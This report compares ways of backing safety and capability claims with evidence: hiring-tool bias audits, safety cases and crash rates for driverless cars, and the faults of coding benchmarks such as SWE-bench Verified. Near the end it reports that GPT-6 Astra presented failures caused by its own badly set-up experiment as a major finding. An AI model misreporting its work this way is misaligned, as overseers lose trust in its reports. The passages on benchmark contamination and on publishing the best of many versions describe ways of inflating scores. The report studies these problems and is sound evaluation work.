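Although the city set the formula, it left many decisions about the data to the employer and the auditor. They can choose the period, combine records from several employers, or in some cases invent the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues pass on a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or models that give the best figures. Stricter rules on data would reduce that risk and keep the common metric. Auditors could also report confidence intervals with almost no extra work, because they already have the counts.

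The city could also write the claim, for example that over the past year the tool selected every group at this employer at no less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The vendor would have no say in the wording. The same counts would support the claim, contradict it or, for many small employers, leave it undecided. Testing whether the tool picks good workers would require a second claim and records of job performance, and an employer that hires a few people a year might never have enough records to settle it.

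## Driverless cars: safety cases and crash rates

The United Nations rules for driverless cars, which governments voted on in June 2026, require a manufacturer to claim that its car is safe and argue for that claim with evidence in a safety case, but they set no score that the car has to reach. This is nearly the opposite of New York's approach, which prescribes the arithmetic and requires no claim. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has its own safety case and also publishes a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers, which serves as a benchmark.

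### What UL 4600 asks for

The US safety organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The developer starts with a top claim, that the car is acceptably safe for its intended use, and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence. The table shows an invented branch of a safety case, for roadworks on freeways.

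| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The car is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver |
| Operating conditions | Freeways in one metropolitan area, day and night, without snow |
| Sub-claim | The car does not enter lanes that a road crew has closed |
| Evidence | 5,000 simulated closures, 200 staged on a test track, and logs of every real closure the cars have met |
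| Warrant | The simulated and staged closures include the layouts of cones, signs and vehicles that local crews use |
| Indicator | Entries into closed lanes per 1,000 closures met, with a limit that reopens the sub-claim |

The standard also contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes for the developer to consider. A developer who leaves out a required item has to explain why it doesn't apply. These lists make it harder to overlook hazards such as roadworks, though no list covers everything a car may meet.

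Someone independent of the development team then assesses the case, but this assessor can work for another part of the same company. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for driving, so two conforming cars could have quite different crash rates. It also doesn't tell engineers how to produce the argument. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* provides some of this guidance, with reusable patterns for safety cases and a process for generating the evidence.

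### Rules made of fixed tests

Federal law, by contrast, requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The brake standard, for example, requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres under set conditions. Any competent laboratory can repeat the test and get much the same result. Manufacturers know in advance what they have to achieve, and regulators don't have to judge the quality of anyone's reasoning.

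A stopping test suits brakes because stopping distance depends mostly on a few physical conditions, such as speed, load and road surface. Driving involves far more combinations of conditions. If a regulator tested a car on ten arrangements of traffic cones, a pass would be weak evidence that the car could handle an eleventh, and the developer could tune the software to the ten. Keeping the arrangements secret would make tuning harder, but ten would still be a narrow sample.

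The EU combined the two approaches in 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* prescribes tests for fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to provide documentation showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### Where tests fit in the UN rules

The UN rules consist of two texts with largely the same content. The first, a Global Technical Regulation, was adopted on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and its adoption isn't final. Under a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

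Under both texts the car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to show this in several ways:

- It runs a safety management system, meaning the procedures by which it finds and controls hazards, and auditors check that system. UN News (2026) notes that it must cover the car's full life cycle.
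- It submits a safety case and describes the operating conditions, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting.
- It tests the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The authority judges whether these test environments are suitable and may ask for demonstrations or further tests.
- After launch, it monitors the cars and reports safety-relevant events to the authority.

The tests here are evidence for claims, the role Khlaaf gave benchmarks, and they also need a warrant. A thousand simulated closures support a claim about real closures only if the simulated cameras and sensors detect cones about as well as the real ones do. The rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible.

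The requirements for driving itself are qualitative. Sidley quotes one from the January draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

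This flexibility lets manufacturers set much of the standard they are judged against. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let each company explain what it means by a competent and careful driver. The company could compare its car with a model of such a driver or specify how one would behave. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another, and it calls for care in choosing and interpreting data on real drivers. A company could therefore make its claim easier to prove by choosing an undemanding reference driver.

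One authority can reject a weak reference driver, but another may accept it. In October, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Countries under the treaty recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient decision in one country could allow the same car on roads elsewhere. Fixed tests would have left authorities less room for lenient decisions.

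China's representative described its national rules as based on the UN draft with additional provisions. The resulting mandatory standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. The United States took part in drafting the UN regulation but isn't obliged to adopt it, and Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, asked the public in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) whether the draft conflicts with US standards.

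### Waymo's own safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo divides hazards into those that come from the system's architecture, those that come from how the car behaves in traffic, and those that arise while the service is running, such as a passenger leaving a door open. It judges the risk both in total and for particular kinds of event, so in principle a dangerous response to one situation is unacceptable even if the overall crash rate is low.

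The paper explains how Waymo builds its safety case but doesn't include the case itself, so readers can't see whether it has a sub-claim about roadworks or what evidence supports it. According to Waymo, the German testing company TÜV SÜD has audited its safety case programme. Such an audit gives some assurance that the company follows a sound process, but it isn't an independent assessment of each claim. A passenger who wants to know whether the cars can handle a closed freeway lane would need that assessment.

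### Building the human baseline

The crash rate is much easier for outsiders to follow. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, an 82% reduction. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds that the gaps were wider for pedestrians and cyclists. Her headline gives the figure as 841 injuries avoided, but Waymo counted crashes, and one crash can injure several people.

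Nobody can count crashes that didn't happen. The 841 is the difference between Waymo's own crashes and an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance, so everything depends on the estimate. The figures come from Waymo's safety data page, and the company's researchers have described the method in journal papers, including one by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) that covered the first 56.7 million miles. The baseline takes four steps:

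1. Count the crashes in police records that injured someone and involved ordinary passenger vehicles, in the same areas and on the same kinds of road.
2. Divide by the miles that people drove there, which transport agencies estimate from traffic counts.
3. Add crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the rate by 0.68.
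4. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile.

The Waymo figures in the comparison come from crashes that the company must report to NHTSA. Both the Waymo and human figures include crashes in which another driver was at fault.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The third step is an obvious place to look for bias, since it raises the human rate by almost half. If the September figures used the same correction, removing it would lower the estimate for human drivers from 1,026 injury crashes to about 698, and Waymo's reduction to about 73%. That is still a large reduction, and the baseline would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold to erase it.

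Another objection is that the human baseline covers everyone on those streets, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The UN rules set the standard as a competent and careful driver, who presumably crashes less often than this average. In 2022 Waymo's researchers made this harder comparison in simulation. They reconstructed a small set of fatal crashes and replaced the driver who had to react with either Waymo's software or a model of a sober person who always watches the road. The software avoided 75% of the collisions and the model 62.5%. This result also favours Waymo, but by a smaller margin and based on far fewer cases.

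### The rate ratio and its uncertainty

To compare two crash rates, researchers divide one by the other:

rate ratio = (driverless crashes / driverless miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

A ratio of 1 means equal crash rates, and 0.18 means 82% fewer crashes. Waymo's announcement gives the difference, 841 crashes, and the percentage, 82%. If 841 is 82% of the expected crashes, human drivers would have had about 1,026 (841/0.82), and Waymo's cars had about 185.

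Crashes are random events, so the same cars with the same software might have had 170 or 200. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of driverless and human crashes. Police records contain so many human crashes that 1/*b* is close to zero, and the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the driverless side. With 185 crashes, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.21, or between 79% and 84% fewer crashes. Chance therefore can't explain the result. The interval covers only chance, however, and would be just as narrow if the baseline were badly wrong.

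An outside study is more useful against that second problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared crash rates over about 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with an interval of about 0.25 to 0.40 based on roughly 64 crashes, so the reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. IIHS and Waymo may have covered different periods and counted different crashes, so their percentages needn't agree. More importantly, a body with no stake in Waymo also found a large difference.

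The IIHS results varied widely between cities. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but by only 35% in San Francisco.

The overall figure therefore depends on where the cars drive. If a company operated only in Phoenix and San Francisco, and human drivers in its place would have had half their crashes in each city, the overall reduction would be about 56%. If the company moved most of its cars to Phoenix, so that 80% of the expected crashes were there, the overall reduction would rise to 68% without any car driving better. The reduction in San Francisco would still be 35%, which is the more relevant figure for people who live there.

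### Why deaths take so many more miles

The most important claim about a driverless car is probably that it kills fewer people than human drivers do, and crash rates offer less evidence for this claim than for any other. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. The figure follows from the 3/*p* rule for rare failures, which also explains why Pieces' error rate was so hard to check.

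Waymo's 271 million miles fall just short of this requirement. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would still have about a 5% chance of causing none. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and 580 million with two. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Counting only crashes that the company caused would reduce the number, but then somebody would have to assign fault in both the driverless and the human crashes.

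These distances also apply only if the system being tested stays the same. Waymo changes its software regularly, so a fleet that needs years to accumulate enough miles will have run many versions by the end, and the earliest miles may provide little evidence about the cars now on the road.

Researchers therefore often use serious injuries as a substitute for deaths. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes causing them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). That would mean three such crashes if, for example, human drivers would have had 60. With so few events the interval would be wide, from about 85% to 99%, but even the low end would be a reduction. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries needs a separate warrant, that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. This is plausible, because both depend largely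 on speed and the force of the impact.

### Three cars in a construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department cited an "imminent hazard" from repeated entries into work zones where people were present, and mentioned similar incidents on 18 May.

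Waymo replied that the work-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. Events without a crash aren't counted in the crash rate. Even if three more injury crashes were added to Waymo's 185, the reduction would still round to 82%.

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they have driven, but on 5 November they couldn't be relied on to stay out of a closed freeway lane. Both findings can be true because the average crash rate contains little information about freeways. The cars began carrying passengers on freeways only in 2025, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. Kusano and colleagues compared only surface streets.

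To test the claim about closures, an auditor would count encounters with closures instead of miles. A single entry would disprove a claim that the cars never enter a closed lane. The auditor would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry to support a claim that the cars enter at most one closure in 1,000. Waymo knows how many closures its cars have met, but the public reports don't give the number, so outsiders can't tell whether three entries in one day reflect a common failure or a rare one.

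Defenders of the crash rate reasonably argue that the freeway ban could lead to more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's advantage on city streets carries over to freeways. Passengers who can't take a driverless car on the freeway will mostly ride with a human driver instead, and human drivers enter work zones too. But the evidence doesn't yet show that the advantage carries over, and freeways involve higher speeds and different hazards. Passengers' average safety also doesn't offset the risk to road crews.

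The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on surface streets. By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In the US, a company recalls vehicles when it finds a safety defect or a breach of a federal standard. A fleet with a low average crash rate can still need a recall, because a defect may matter only in conditions the cars rarely encounter.

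### Nimrod and the search for confirming evidence

A safety case is supposed to identify such conditions before cars encounter them on the road, and Waymo had one. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California was the second in 2026. Whatever evidence persuaded the company to resume the rides after the first halt was not enough to prevent another.

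Critics argue that failures like this happen because the people who write a safety case want to reach its top claim, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, because people looking for ways to cause an accident find hazards that people defending a conclusion overlook. She also pointed out that supporters of safety cases had little empirical evidence that the method prevents accidents.

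The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the safety case the year before to find dangers of this kind.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case saw their task as documenting something they already believed.

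That assumption rested on Nimrod's track record. Thirty years of flying was real evidence about the aircraft's overall accident rate, but poor evidence that fuel couldn't reach a hot pipe, because that required a rare combination of events. A driverless car company with an 82% reduction in injury crashes is similarly tempted to treat an awkward finding as unimportant.

Unlike a safety case, the crash rate can reflect hazards that no engineer thought of, because it counts every reported injury crash, whatever the cause. If the writer of a safety case fails to think of a hazard, neither the argument nor the evidence will cover it.

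### How defenders reply

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and making them short enough for the people who operate the equipment to read. Other defenders of safety cases have suggested changes to how people write and check them.

The most common safeguard is independent review, which UL 4600 requires. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off work without checking it properly. Formal independence isn't enough if the reviewer lacks time or access, or doesn't want to upset a customer. Reviewers would have better incentives if the regulator paid them and their job was to look for ways the claim could be false.

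Defenders also propose listing, beside each claim, the doubts that would defeat it. The writers can't close a claim until they have answered each doubt or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. For the sub-claim about closed lanes, one doubt might be that crews sometimes close a road with patrol cars instead of cones. The list wouldn't guarantee that someone thinks of this, but it would let an assessor see which recorded doubts are unanswered. It would also have made it hard to present the Nimrod case as finished while 70% of its hazards were open or unclassified.

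**Monitored indicators** cover problems that nobody anticipated before launch. In UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit attached to a particular claim, and the limit serves as a decision rule that stays in force after the audit. If the cars exceed it, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer must find out what was wrong with the argument. With an indicator like the one in the table, the entries in May would have reopened the sub-claim about closures, and the DMV is in effect asking Waymo for new evidence on that sub-claim as a condition of lifting the ban.

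A good indicator has to give warning before people get hurt. The European Commission has described research on whether some indicators do this, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the estimated time to a collision did so with an AUC of 0.832, both much better than chance. Neither indicator would have warned of a car entering an empty closed lane, where there is no vehicle in front. A developer therefore needs separate indicators for different hazards and has to identify those hazards first.

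NHTSA has begun work on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and work zones, and is taking comments until July 2027. None of these replies fully meets Leveson's demand for evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. To get that evidence, researchers would have to compare companies or regulators that use safety cases with others that don't. The UN rules may eventually make this comparison possible for cars, if countries adopt them at different times and report crashes in the same way.

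## Coding benchmarks and the claim that a model can do software work

Unlike Waymo's crash rate, which counts events on real roads, most language model benchmarks count answers to set problems, so anyone who wants to know how a model would do at real work has to infer it from those answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows how hard that inference can be. After OpenAI released it in August 2024, it became a standard score for AI developers to quote when they launched a new model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and recommended that other developers stop too.

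### How a task is built and graded

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. Someone reports a fault in an "issue", a programmer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers merge the change into the code or send it back. In one case, Django, a widely used framework for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The fix changed a single symbol in each of two text patterns.

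OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how such a case becomes a test. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. The grader runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break something else. A task counts as passed only if every test passes, and the model's score is the share of tasks passed.

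The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a new version as a more reliable measure. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, three to each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 still had flaws.

### Four claims that one score might support

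Suppose a model scores 80%. Its developer could use the score to support any of these claims, each broader than the one before:

- **It solved 80% of these issues.** This needs evidence that the tests accept correct patches and reject wrong ones.
- **It would solve about 80% of similar issues.** This also needs evidence that the model had not already seen the answers, and that the 500 issues resemble the others.
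- **Maintainers would accept its code for about 80% of such issues.** Someone has to show the patches to maintainers and record what they decide.
- **It can do a software engineer's job.** The evidence has to cover the rest of the job, including work that no automatic test can grade.

The 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, all written in Python, and nearly half the tasks are from Django. If they were a random sample of similar issues, chance alone would make the 80% uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for differences between these projects and other software, so a company with a large codebase in another language has little reason to expect the same result.

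### Five kinds of validity

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, offers a method for checking whether a benchmark score supports a claim about a model. Their summary for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), reduces the method to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? A score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so calling a benchmark valid makes little sense without naming the claim.

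Auditors first ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. Accuracy at arithmetic and whether maintainers merge a patch are criteria, while intelligence and "software engineering ability" are constructs. Developers often move from claims about a criterion to claims about a construct without saying so. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of science questions, whose results companies have used to support broad claims about reasoning.

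The framework then distinguishes five kinds of validity. The table applies each to SWE-bench Verified.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | For SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover what the claim is about? | They cover fixes to 12 Python projects, but not planning, design or other languages |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a direct measure of the outcome? | An evaluator can compare test results with maintainers' decisions on the same patches |
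| Construct | Does the score reflect the ability named in the claim? | A model might pass by remembering the published fix |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | An evaluator can try newer issues and private code |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the score? | A firm might stop reviewing code too early, and developers might train for the test |

The five kinds specify what the warrant must cover but not how much evidence is enough, so an auditor still needs a decision rule.

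### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI examined the tests because scores had almost stopped rising. The best published result went from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

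In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to improve pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A programmer who solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features the task didn't describe. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs in a single pull request, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

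The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, so it does not mean that most of the benchmark is faulty. But 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500, well above Epoch's estimate. If all 82 were impossible, a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the leading models in early 2026 would have almost reached that limit.

GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, so the company suspected contamination, which means that a model was trained on the test material. The 12 projects are public, and AI developers commonly train models on public code. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

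To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in 15 rounds of prompts. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited both the description and the fix for the Django username task when given only the task's number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used a further model to check the strongest examples for leaks and then reviewed them manually.

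Contamination and faulty tests affect different claims. A model that writes the username fix from memory has still fixed Django, so contamination does little harm to the claim that the model solved these issues, but it badly weakens the claim that the model would do as well on new ones. Faulty tests make the first claim unreliable even for a model that has never seen the answers. They mostly lower scores, while contamination raises them. OpenAI reported no estimate of either effect in percentage points, so nobody can correct an old score of 80% by a known amount.

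OpenAI's judgment calls for caution because its own models competed on the benchmark, and Anthropic's had led for most of the benchmark's history. OpenAI did publish its examples, including ones that reflected badly on its own model. Epoch, which doesn't sell models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, has longer and more realistic tasks, but it soon had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review.

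These counts cast doubt on the high scores as well as the failures. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests miss an incomplete fix, but the agents' review found only about 30 such tasks. The model may have passed the others by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required, or the reviewers may have mistaken some sound tasks for broken ones.

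OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write for benchmarking and keep private. This reduces contamination, but makes it harder for outsiders to find a test that requires a function name the task description doesn't mention. An independent auditor with access to the tasks could check them without publishing them.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

A project's maintainers can reject a patch that passes every test, for instance because it duplicates existing code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers worked in GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

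The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the reported problem. The patches that failed to fix the problem also count against the narrowest claim, because the grader had marked those issues as solved.

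The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR left this uncertainty out of its error margins. Recalculating with 54% and 80% puts the gap at roughly 15 to 30 points, so a gap remains at both ends of the range. METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, and the models' scores were still only about half of what the grader gave them.

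METR favoured the models by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though projects normally require tests. Other features of the study worked against the models, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

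For these five models, the evidence contradicts the claim that maintainers would accept their first attempts as often as the benchmark score suggests. It doesn't settle whether maintainers would accept the code after a round of comments. The newest of the five was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. METR found weak signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but they mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

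The gap may help explain why METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, even though the best models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Developers may save little time if they have to find out what is wrong with half of the passing patches.

### Can the models do the rest of the job?

Software engineers also decide what to build, and nobody writes the tests for that in advance. Epoch tested models on open-ended work by giving them its own employees' tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. It graded the results against a list of what it expects from its staff. The tasks come from a research group, so the study is only partly relevant to software jobs, but its evidence comes from a job instead of a benchmark.

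In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that matter most. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models.

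*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard for employees, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, yet the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale.

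An index can hide differences even among its own benchmarks. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation of models, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company choosing between the two by the overall index would have picked the model with the weaker software results.

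The October study averaged results over five categories of work at one employer. If the November study did the same, with equal weights, a large lead in one or two categories could account for the whole 17-point gap, and another employer's tasks might favour the other model. The November study therefore shows that two models that tie on the index can differ greatly at a particular workplace, but it is weaker evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

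Epoch's 65% is also not the share of its work that AI can do. Before the October study, Epoch removed a task that involved making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes the test more useful for comparing new models, but it lowers the average. To measure the share of its work that AI can do, Epoch would have to keep those tasks and weight each task by the employee time it takes.

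For Epoch's own jobs in late 2026, the evidence contradicts the claim that a model can do the whole job unsupervised but supports narrower claims about particular tasks. A software company that wanted to know whether a model could do its engineers' jobs would have to grade the model on the work those engineers do.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has drawn unusual scrutiny, and most benchmarks offer less evidence that they measure what their names suggest. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The experts answered the same set of questions about what each benchmark measured, how its makers chose the tasks and how they scored the answers.

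Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models, so a reader often can't tell whether a two-point lead could be due to chance. Nearly half measured a quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no agreed definition. About 27% used convenience samples, meaning material that was easy to get, such as questions from a maths exam that bans calculators. Examiners choose numbers for these questions that are easy to work with, so a model could do well on them and still make mistakes with large numbers.

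The review has eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

- define the quality to be measured
- keep other skills from affecting the score
- choose tasks that represent the whole subject
- state the limits of any reused data
- prepare for contamination
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors
- explain why the score supports the intended claim

SWE-bench is partly a convenience sample, because its makers took issues and tests that programmers had written for one another. This made the tasks realistic, but it also explains many of the faults that OpenAI found. A programmer who writes a test to protect one fix has no reason to allow for every other correct solution. Hiring engineers to write new tasks avoids this problem, but it costs much more and may make the tasks less realistic.

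A missing justification doesn't prove that a score is misleading. Bean and colleagues checked what the makers had done and reported, and some benchmarks that failed may still measure what their makers say they measure. An auditor who wants to rely on one of them would have to collect the missing evidence first.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

A careful benchmark can still mislead if a company takes it many times and publishes only its best result. Shivalika Singh and colleagues documented this on the website Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. It let a few large companies privately test unreleased versions of their models and choose which result to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

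Reporting only the best score from 27 versions can raise a company's score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score differs from the true one by a random error. If the typical size of that error (its standard deviation) is *s*, a single test is correct on average, but the best of 27 will on average be about 2*s* too high. If *s* is 8 points, the company gains about 16 points by selection alone. If the versions differ, the company also gains by finding the one that voters like best, and voters may like a chatty style that is unrelated to accuracy.

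New votes after a release would gradually correct the random part, as long as the company released the version it tested, but they wouldn't correct for tuning to the voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues found that large companies had a further advantage because they received far more of the site's voting data and could train on it. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Companies can do something similar with a coding benchmark by trying many prompts, or by changing the software that lets the model open files and run tests. Epoch says on its page that it significantly upgraded its own version of this software in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable, even for the same model. An auditor should ask how many versions and setups a company tried, and either get all the results or rerun the chosen version on tasks that weren't used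 to choose it. The decision rule for Pieces' error rate guarded against the same kind of selection by fixing the number of summaries in advance.

### Mistakes in the checks themselves

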